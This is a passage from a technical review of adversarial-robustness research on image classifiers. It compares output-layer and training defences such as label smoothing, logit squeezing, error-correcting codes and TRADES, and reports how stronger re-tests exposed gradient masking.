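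Their explanation is that label smoothing constrains the logits only at the training images, and adding noise extends this constraint to nearby inputs. This is plausible, but random noise hardly ever points in the direction an attacker would choose. A network's logits can therefore be nearly constant on noisy copies of an image and still change sharply along an adversarial direction.

### Results with Gaussian noise on CIFAR

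For CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained wide ResNets with strong penalties and noise with a standard deviation of 30/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of these networks and an adversarially trained one. The attacks had a maximum-norm limit of 8/255, and PGD ran for 20 steps from a random start. The margin loss measures the logit margin directly.

| Network | Clean | FGSM, margin loss | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
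|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.95 | 90.70 | 70.38 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Logit squeezing | 90.49 | 71.08 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
| Adversarial training | 87.25 | 55.57 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

Logit squeezing appears to beat adversarial training with about a quarter of the training computation, but its accuracy fell to 40.94% when Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps on the margin loss to 1,000. They concede that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks. Using nine random starts with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 52.30% to 49.86%, but they report no attack that combines many starts with many steps.

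The 30-percentage-point difference between FGSM and the 1,000-step attack shows that the gradient at the original image poorly predicts where the boundary lies. The distance formula uses only this gradient. Even for the adversarially trained network, the formula predicted an accuracy of 54.97%, close to the accuracy under FGSM but well above that under PGD.

The choice of loss can matter even more with label smoothing. Another of their networks, trained longer with stronger noise, was 46.82% accurate under PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 19.27% accurate under PGD on the margin loss.

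On CIFAR-100, a network with logit squeezing scored 30.91% under 20 steps of PGD and 26.00% under 200 steps. An adversarially trained network scored 17.08% and 16.50%. However, the second network was trained on attacks with only two steps, and all the tests used only the cross-entropy loss.

### Re-tests of logit pairing and squeezing

Kannan and colleagues claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial logit pairing under targeted attacks with a maximum-norm limit of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the published network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD instead of the default 20. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of the images. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom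 and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. The re-test therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it does not directly refute the published figure.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three penalties more widely. Like Kannan and colleagues, they used Gaussian noise when training the networks for clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images, first under a standard PGD attack from one starting point and then under their strongest attack. The strongest attack used more and larger steps, with 10,000 random starts per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The maximum-norm limits were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual limit for that dataset.

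| Method | MNIST, standard | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |

The two methods that don't use adversarial examples lost almost all their apparent robustness. Adversarial logit pairing kept much more of its accuracy and did slightly better than adversarial training. On the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset, though, accuracy under targeted attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% for a network that Kannan and colleagues had released.

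Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima, where PGD can get stuck. This differs from the rounding problem in defensive distillation, because small logits do not saturate softmax. On MNIST, PGD with more and larger steps lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%, and additional random starts lowered it to 5.0%.

These results also cast doubt on the MNIST figures of Shafahi and colleagues. One of their networks, which combined logit squeezing and noise at nearly the same settings, had an accuracy of 72.44% under 40 steps of PGD, close to the 70.6% in the re-test. Its accuracy would probably have fallen in the same way under many random starts. The comparison is less direct on CIFAR-10, where Shafahi and colleagues used a stronger penalty, more noise and half the perturbation limit.

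### Re-tests of label smoothing

Fu and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9 and no adversarial examples, and it reached a clean accuracy of 94.74%. The table compares this network with an adversarially trained one under attacks limited to 8/255 in maximum norm.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
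| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 starts | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| ODI, 20 starts | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

The label-smoothing network fell from 74.83% to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained one lost about two points. Several results for label smoothing are clear signs of gradient masking. FGSM succeeded more often than 20 steps of PGD, and 10 steps of PGD succeeded more often than 20 smaller steps. The transferred attack, which used none of the network's gradients, was far stronger than ordinary PGD. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also reports masking when label smoothing is part of single-step adversarial training.

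Switching from cross-entropy loss to margin loss barely helped the attacker, so the scale of the logits was not the main obstacle. The starting point mattered much more. ODI first moves the image in a direction that changes the logits randomly, then runs PGD from there, and repeats this 20 times. The Carlini-Wagner attack also depended on the starting point. At a Euclidean limit of 140/255, accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image and 8.49% when it started from a black one.

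Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing brings no real or stable robustness, but still recommend it where a quick, easy, low-level defence is needed. Their transfer result is a strong argument against this advice, because an attacker who trains an ordinary network on the same kind of data can fool the smoothed network on most images without any access to it.

### Attacks without gradients

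Kanai and colleagues provide the best evidence that these penalties do more than mask gradients. They attacked networks trained without adversarial examples, using Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the loss at random nearby points. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with perturbations limited to a maximum norm of 8/255.

| Network and attack | No penalty | Logit squeezing | Label smoothing | Bounded logits |
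|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SPSA | 0.3 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| ResNet-18, Square Attack | 0.3 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
| Wide ResNet, SPSA | 0.1 | 42.1 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| Wide ResNet, Square Attack | 0.2 | 30.2 | 38.4 | 30.8 |

The SPSA results are weak evidence, because an attack that follows estimated gradients can also get stuck at local maxima. In Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST tests, logit squeezing had 54.1% accuracy under SPSA but 5.0% under their strongest PGD attack.

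Bounding the logits can also hinder a gradient attack in much the same way as softRmax. The bounding function is flat at its maximum, and beyond that point a larger input lowers the output. To check for this effect, Kanai and colleagues computed PGD perturbations with tanh in place of their function and tested them on the original network. After ordinary training, this made the attack more successful only at perturbation limits above 10/255, so the function's shape is probably not the main reason for the gain at 8/255. However, local maxima from earlier layers could still hinder both versions of the attack.

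They also found that the average maximum-norm Lipschitz constant of ResNet-18's convolutional layers fell from 19.6 to 11.2 with bounded logits. This is only weak evidence of lower sensitivity, because ResNet-18's batch normalisation can undo the effect of smaller weights.

The Square Attack results are harder to dismiss because the attack uses random search instead of gradients. They show that an attacker with 5,000 queries finds fewer adversarial examples. But random search can miss examples that exist, and Kanai and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty separately for each attack, which favours the defences. Fu and colleagues' label-smoothing network had the same wide ResNet design and faced the same perturbation limit, and ODI reduced its accuracy to 0.15%. The most likely explanation for both results is that label smoothing makes adversarial examples harder to find without moving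 them much further from the original images.

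## Class prototypes and error-correcting codes in the output layer

Label smoothing sets a target for the gaps between logits. Some output layers, such as softRmax and the harmonic loss, instead give each class a target point and label an image by the nearest one. Two such layers from 2019 were reported to be highly robust: the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which fixes a centre for each class in feature space, and error-correcting output codes, which give each class a binary codeword. In independent tests in 2020, both showed almost none of that robustness.

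### Softmax as a nearest-centroid rule

An ordinary linear layer with softmax already assigns each image to a nearest point. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, prove this for a layer without biases. Let f be the image's feature vector, which is the output of the last hidden layer, and let w_k be the weight vector of class k, so that the class's logit is f · w_k. Adding the same vector v to every w_k adds f · v to every logit, which changes neither the label nor the softmax probabilities. If the features have at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, some v makes all the vectors w_k + v equally long, except in degenerate cases such as three weight vectors on one line. These vectors are the centroids c_k, and

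‖f − c_k‖² = ‖f‖² − 2 f · c_k + ‖c_k‖².

As with softRmax, only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the nearest centroid.

For example, if two classes have weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1), adding v = (−1, 1) to each gives the centroids (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which both have length √5. Features of (1, 1) produce logits of 3 and 1, and are 1 away from the first centroid and 2.2 away from the second. Features of (10, 10) produce logits of 30 and 10, so softmax assigns the first class a probability of almost 1, although these features are 12 away from its centroid.

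Hess and colleagues argue that this distance matters for robustness. If the features have a Lipschitz constant L, the geometry of the centroids guarantees the label within a radius of

(D/2 − r) / L,

where D is the distance from the predicted class's centroid to the nearest other centroid, and r is the distance from the features to their own centroid. (Hess and colleagues' version also contains the distance between the attacked image's features and the wrong centroid, which nobody knows in advance.)

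The guarantee shrinks as r grows, but the actual margin does not necessarily shrink with it. In the example, the features (1, 1) are 0.63 from the boundary and (10, 10) are 6.3 from it, though the formula guarantees nothing for (10, 10). Distance from a centroid alone therefore does not show that an image is easy to attack.

### Doubt based on distance

Hess and colleagues replaced softmax with a layer whose confidence in class k is exp(−‖f − c_k‖²), where f is the image's feature vector and c_k is the mean feature vector of the class's training images. The layer does not divide by the sum over classes, so an image far from every class mean gets a confidence near 0 for every class. The confidence is 0.37 at a distance of 1 from the class mean and 0.02 at a distance of 2. They then trained the network further to pull each image's features towards the mean of its class.

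Hess and colleagues tested this "Gauss network" on CIFAR-10 with one-pixel attacks, which change a single pixel by any amount. Over three training runs, these attacks fooled ordinary VGG16 networks on 44% to 52% of 500 test images and Gauss versions on 13% to 18%. For ResNet-18, the rates fell from 33–34% to 5–7%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The only other attack they used was FGSM on MNIST, where the Gauss network's accuracy fell more slowly as the perturbation grew. They did not test iterative gradient attacks or attacks designed for the new layer, so the results do not show that the boundaries moved away from the images.

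OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, adds an "unknown" class to the classifier's output. It computes the mean logit vector of each class from correctly classified training images. When a new image's logits lie unusually far from the means of the likely classes, OpenMax moves probability from those classes to "unknown". It can therefore change the predicted label even when the weights are fixed. Bendale and Boult reported that OpenMax corrected or rejected many adversarial images, but they had made those images by attacking softmax rather than OpenMax.

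Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenMax using one ImageNet network. They tried to alter each of eight photographs so that the network would assign it to each of the 999 wrong classes. An ordinary targeted attack, which aims for a very high logit for the target and very low ones for the rest, succeeded on 99.3% to 100% of the targets with softmax and 64.5% to 91.0% with OpenMax, depending on the photograph. Such extreme logits probably lie far from any class mean, so OpenMax often labels the altered image "unknown".

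The advantage disappeared when the attack imitated the mean logits that OpenMax relies on. The attack then succeeded on 97.2% to 100% of the targets, and the quality of the altered images did not differ significantly between softmax and OpenMax. OpenMax rejected two abstract patterns and two images of random noise as "unknown", but after small changes it assigned them to the attacker's chosen class in about 95% to 98% of attempts. Rozsa and colleagues used only twelve images, but they tested each with about a thousand targets, and the results were nearly the same for all twelve.

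### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed softmax from training altogether. Their loss is

½‖f − μ_y‖²,

where μ_y is the centre of the correct class y. The centres stay fixed during training, and the network predicts the class whose centre is nearest.

All the centres lie at the same distance from the origin, 10 in the main experiments. Pang and colleagues place them so that the smallest angle between any two is as wide as possible. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle. With ten, the angle between any two centres is 96.4 degrees, slightly wider than the 90 degrees between softRmax's unit vectors, and the centres are 14.9 apart.

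Pang and colleagues start from the finding that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. Because they cannot add images, they pack the features of existing ones more densely, so that each image has more neighbours of its own class. Softmax cross-entropy spreads features out, because its loss keeps falling as they move outwards. But dense packing does not guarantee robustness, since a network can cluster each class tightly in feature space and still let a small change in an image move its features from one cluster to another.

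The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for ResNet-32 networks that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples. PGD was untargeted, with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255.

| Training loss | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Same fixed centres, through softmax | 92.4 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| Centre loss, random fixed centres | 92.3 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
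| Centre loss, optimal fixed centres | 92.7 | 36.0 | 24.8 |

The loss appears to matter more than where the centres are placed. With the same centres, a softmax loss reached 9.7%, because it depends only on how much nearer features are to the correct centre than to the others and does not pull them towards it. The centre loss reached 18.4% even with randomly placed centres.

Under SPSA, accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as Pang and colleagues increased the number of samples per gradient estimate, approaching the 24.8% under PGD. They took this as evidence against gradient masking. But the PGD figure was unreliable. When they doubled the perturbation limit, 50 steps of targeted PGD left 13.4% of images correctly classified, while untargeted PGD left 17.5%. An untargeted attack has the easier task, so this one must have missed adversarial examples.

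As with softRmax, an attack that follows the loss can move the features in the wrong direction, because raising the centre loss pushes them away from the correct centre but not necessarily towards another one.

### The 2020 re-test of the centre loss

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds with full knowledge of the finished defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results from such attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They offered to share their code or adversarial examples with the defences' designers, and all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked.

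On the centre-loss network, the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This fits the squared distance of 222 between two centres, since the logits are negative distances to the centres. Gaps of this size saturate softmax, as in defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. An attack fitted to the nearest-centre rule lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

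The two groups disagree about the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues write that Pang and colleagues attacked the cross-entropy loss and did not analyse adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues describe attacks on their own loss and call them adaptive. Either way, the original attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed for nearly all the images they left correctly classified. The starting figure of 24% matches the network trained without adversarial examples, so the re-test does not cover the centre loss combined with adversarial training.

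### Codewords instead of single scores

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed an idea from communications engineering, where long codewords let a receiver recover a message after noise has corrupted some of its bits. They assign each class a codeword of N bits, each −1 or +1. The network outputs N logits, and tanh turns each into a bit score between −1 and 1. If s is the vector of bit scores and c_k the codeword of class k, the class's probability is

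p_k = max(s · c_k, 0) / (max(s · c_1, 0) + … + max(s · c_K, 0)).

All codewords have the same length as vectors, so the class with the highest probability is also the class with the nearest codeword.

A small code with eight bits could look like this:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | + − + − + − + − |
| Dog | + + − − + + − − |
| Truck | + − − + + − − + |

Any two of these codewords differ in four places, so their Hamming distance is 4. If the network outputs cat's codeword exactly, the products s · c_k are 8 for cat and 0 for the others, so cat has a probability of 1. The next table shows what happens as an attacker flips, one by one, the bits in which cat differs from dog.

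| Bits flipped | Cat | Dog | Truck | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

When a classifier picks the class with the nearest codeword, the label stays the same as long as an attack flips fewer than half of the bits that distinguish the correct codeword from any other. One-hot labels differ in only two bits, so a single flip produces a tie. Verma and Swami use Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half their bits. With 16 bits the distance is 8, the largest possible for ten classes.

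This protection assumes that every score is close to −1 or 1. Dog overtakes cat when the four scores that distinguish them, counted as positive where they agree with cat, sum to less than zero. Scores of −1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 sum to −0.1, so dog wins even though only one bit has flipped. The protection also assumes that the bits fail separately. If one network computes all of them, a single change to the image may push many scores in the wrong direction, so Verma and Swami divided each code among four networks.

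A second argument for expecting robustness concerns confidence. With two classes, one-hot codewords and a logistic function in place of tanh, logits of 5 and 3 give the first class a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.88 under softmax. Far more logit vectors therefore produce uncertain predictions. But this decoding preserves the order of the logits, so by itself it does not move any decision boundary.

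The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last column is the share of random-noise images for which the network's highest probability was below 0.9.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Noise images below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.4 | 7.0 | 40.4 |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6 | 9.9 | 70.0 |
| One-hot code, two networks | 87.7 | 10.0 | 49.5 |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 88.8 | 51.5 | 99.9 |
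| 32-bit code, four networks | 89.1 | 57.4 | 98.9 |
| 64-bit code, four networks | 89.6 | 60.1 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 98.1 |

Neither the longer code nor the division among networks improved robustness much alone, but together they appeared to beat adversarial training. Verma and Swami argue that this is because the logits are about equally sensitive to the image in all their networks, so moving the logits between codewords that are farther apart requires a larger change to the image. Like the magnitude-margin ratio, this argument relies only on the gradient at the original image.

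### Re-tests of the codes

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the code network still had nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, half the pixel range. At that limit an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, so accuracy well above chance means the attack failed to find examples that must exist. Verma and Swami had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy eventually dropped to near zero as the limit grew.

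The cause was partly numerical. The software took the logarithm of the combined bit scores, applied softmax, and then took another logarithm to compute the attack's loss. Rounding errors in this chain corrupted the gradients. This masking was an accident of implementation, since the correct gradients could be computed without the unstable steps. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps, accuracy at 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%, and a more thorough search brought it under 5%.

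Zhang, Tondi and colleagues tested the idea separately in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020). They set the attacker a harder task, which was to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. They built their own networks with one branch per bit, which should make the bits more independent than in the original design. The table gives the percentage of 300 images on which each attack succeeded at its strongest setting. The code had 16 bits for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and 32 bits for photographs of traffic signs in 32 classes.

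| Dataset | Code, adjusted Carlini-Wagner attack | Code, fitted attack | Softmax, Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 42.3 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| MNIST | 57.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

On the traffic signs, the longer code stopped the existing attack on most images but not the fitted one, which succeeded more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack did against softmax. The perturbations were somewhat larger with codes. On CIFAR-10, the typical change per pixel value was about 3.1 steps out of 255 with the code and 2.6 with softmax, converted from the decibel scale that Zhang and colleagues use. The change was around 50% larger with the code on the traffic signs and 40% larger on MNIST. Codes may therefore move the boundary outwards a little, although the fitted attack does not necessarily find the smallest change, and the averages cover different sets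 of successfully attacked images.

The code network's low confidence on adversarial images was just as easy to defeat. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the correct class of clean images an average probability of 0.91. Under the smallest successful perturbations, it gave the wrong class only 0.55, as Verma and Swami had predicted. When Zhang and colleagues allowed perturbations about 40% larger, the wrong class's probability reached 0.99, so a confidence threshold could no longer separate attacked images from clean ones.

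### Learned codes

Later designs learn more of the output layer from data. In *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), Song, Kang and Tay train all the bit classifiers together instead of separately. They report up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's design. This comparison is weak evidence of robustness, because the fitted attack later reduced the older design's accuracy to under 5%.

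*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) learns the codewords from data. Its networks first learn features by recognising altered copies of the same image, and each class's codeword is then the average output for that class's images. Extra loss terms push the codewords of different classes apart and discourage different bits from carrying the same information. One version keeps updating the codewords as the network changes, while another fixes the finished codewords and trains a new network from scratch to reproduce them.

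On CIFAR-10, the network with changing codewords had an accuracy of 90.28% on clean images, 40.77% under FGSM and 3.21% under PGD. With fixed codewords, it was 84.28%, 21.94% and 14.51%. An ordinary network had 0% under PGD, so fixed codewords helped, but the improvement was small given that clean accuracy was six points lower than with changing codewords. On traffic signs, fixed codewords gave 12.96% under PGD and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 57.85%. Two of the three learned codes had lower PGD accuracy on traffic signs than a network with the same kind of pretraining and no codes.

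Chou and Chen do not state the perturbation limit, and they used only FGSM and PGD. Their robustness figures are therefore upper limits, and the history of the earlier codes suggests that an attack designed for their defence would lower them. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences they examined, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They argue that a claim of robustness must be tested with a strong attack designed for the particular defence, but they do not claim that the techniques behind these defences are worthless.

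### Sparsemax, Taylor softmax and spherical softmax

Sparsemax, Taylor softmax and spherical softmax replace softmax's exponential without adding target points. Taylor softmax gives each class a weight of 1 + z + z²/2, and spherical softmax gives it a weight of z². These two can change the predicted label, because a strongly negative logit also gets a large weight. With logits of −4 and 1, both favour the first class. An evaluator therefore cannot simply attack the raw logits, as they could with softRmax.

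Delattre and colleagues obtained their gain, partly with sparsemax, by smoothing a network whose weights were already fixed. I have not checked whether training with any of these functions improves robustness, or whether there are independent re-tests of prototype and code layers from 2025 or 2026.

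## Output and weight settings inside adversarial training

Researchers also combine cautious output and weight settings with adversarial training. The gains are small, but several come with AutoAttack results.

### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

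minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max J(θ, x + δ, y).

θ stands for the weights, x is a training image with label y, and J is the loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the limit ε that maximises the loss, and the minimisation is ordinary training on the worst version of each image. If the cross-entropy loss stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed perturbation, the correct class always has more than half the probability, so no allowed attack can change the predicted label.

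Computing the exact maximum for a deep network takes far too long, so training approximates it with PGD, often in ten steps, and updates the weights using the altered images. This typically makes training more than ten times slower.

PGD may miss the worst perturbation. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were almost the same. When Mosbach and colleagues tested networks with logit squeezing, however, extra starting points removed most of the remaining accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks.

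Adversarial training generates its examples by following gradients through the output function, so an output layer that misdirects PGD also weakens the training. The network then learns to resist only the perturbations that PGD finds. With softRmax, for example, PGD would push images with a logit margin above 1 further into the tail, and training would include few of the perturbations that lead to the decision boundary. Wang and Loog did not combine softRmax with adversarial training.

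### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. The first is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The second, the boundary error, is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

Accuracy on clean inputs can conflict with robustness to attack. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can change every prediction. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

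Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

loss = cross-entropy(p, y) + β · max KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the probability vector for the clean image and q the one for the attacked image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p_k · ln(p_k/q_k) over all classes, which is 0 when the two vectors are equal. The penalty directly discourages changes in the probabilities near each training image. It doesn't use the label, so a network could minimize it by giving every image the same probabilities. The cross-entropy term prevents this.

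Suppose an attack changes the cat picture's logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 3 and 1, putting the picture on the boundary between cat and dog. The divergence is 0.318. With β = 6, the total loss is 0.17 + 6 × 0.318 = 2.08, so the penalty contributes far more than the loss on the clean image.

To find q, TRADES runs PGD on the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

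Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a maximum-norm limit of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

A larger network with β = 6 reached 56.61% under the same attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists it at 53.08%, so PGD overestimated its robustness by about 3.5 points. TRADES also won a 2018 competition in which attackers could see only the defending networks' predicted labels. Misleading gradients could not have protected it directly there, although attackers could still use transferred examples. TRADES remains a common baseline, and *SORA* (2026) runs it with β = 6.

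### When TRADES masks gradients

TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between clean and attacked logits. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for gradient masking in TRADES. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. The table compares two of these runs, with results in percent.

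| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network's true robust accuracy is at most about half that of the regular network, even though it scores higher on both clean images and images attacked with PGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded against the unstable network far more often than PGD did, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. Researchers often use PGD to choose which version of a network to keep, and this can favour the masked one.

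Li and colleagues call a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 exceeds that under Square Attack by at least eight points. With a batch size of 256, all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none at β = 3 or 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more frequent.

They attribute this to the network adapting to the particular attack used in its training. At some points, it classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works. Some runs recovered by themselves. Adding noise to the images in ten batches after a warning sign raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%.

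These results give little reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 scores for TRADES on RobustBench, because masking was rare on CIFAR-10 and RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. But they make results for TRADES with a small β hard to trust when PGD was the only attack used.

### Weight decay

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings of 21 adversarial-training methods and found three values of weight decay (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005). They then trained the same networks with each value. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at 8/255 for WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet with 34 layers.

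| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy rose by 7.2 points under PGD and by 5.8 points, about a fifth less, under the stronger AutoAttack. A larger network, WRN-34-20, gained 5.7 points under AutoAttack. TRADES also gained between 2.3 and 3.8 points under AutoAttack when Pang and colleagues increased its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005.

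Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such gains. In five TRADES runs with different seeds, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was only 0.10 points.

Smaller weight decay made the networks learn faster but lose robustness earlier in training. Pang and colleagues tested whether this earlier loss alone explained the difference in robustness by lowering the learning rate before the loss began. The networks with smaller weight decay then matched the others in accuracy on clean images but were still less robust.

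They also plotted slices through the space around an image, and the decision boundary lay further from the image with a weight decay of 0.0005. This is consistent with a wider input margin, but a few slices cannot establish the margin's typical size. It is also unclear why weight decay helps. In networks with batch normalisation, it mostly changes how fast the weights change direction, so the gain does not show that smaller weights flatten the network's function.

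### Label smoothing

In the same experiments, label smoothing added less than one point when combined with adversarial training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent for different smoothing strengths α.

| Network | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51 | 48.76 | 49.20 | 49.24 | 48.83 |
| WRN-34-10 | 52.19 | 52.74 | 53.00 | 52.70 | 52.71 |

More smoothing does not always improve robustness. For WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD-10 rose until α = 0.4, but AutoAttack accuracy peaked at α = 0.2. On the larger WRN-34-20, with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.02 points at α = 0.1 and lowered it by 0.25 points at α = 0.2.

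Pang and colleagues also attacked the ResNet-18 networks with 1,000 PGD steps on the logit margin, from ten starting points. Accuracy was 50.55% without smoothing, 50.90% at α = 0.2 and 50.44% at α = 0.4. Smoothing therefore didn't create the large false gains that it created in ordinary training. Adversarial training had already made the networks robust, so masking could exaggerate their robustness only slightly.

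### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a deep network can often keep training after it fits every example without becoming less accurate on new images. But in adversarial training, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) describe in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* how the loss on attacked test images starts to rise while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling.

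*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) named this robust overfitting and linked its onset to the first scheduled drop in the learning rate. It affects TRADES as well as ordinary adversarial training. Stopping training early gives about as much robust accuracy as most more elaborate methods proposed by then.

The maximum inside the objective may contribute. A slight change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, which makes the gradient jump. *PRBench* (2025) describes a theory by Xiao and co-authors in which this lack of smoothness adds a term to the error on new images.

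Too little weight decay can do harm in adversarial training, even if more than the usual amount doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Pang and colleagues found that robust overfitting starts earlier with weaker decay, while *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that L1 and L2 penalties do not prevent it. These findings can both hold, because the 2020 overfitting study tried L2 strengths from 0.0005 upwards and Pang and colleagues tried values below that.

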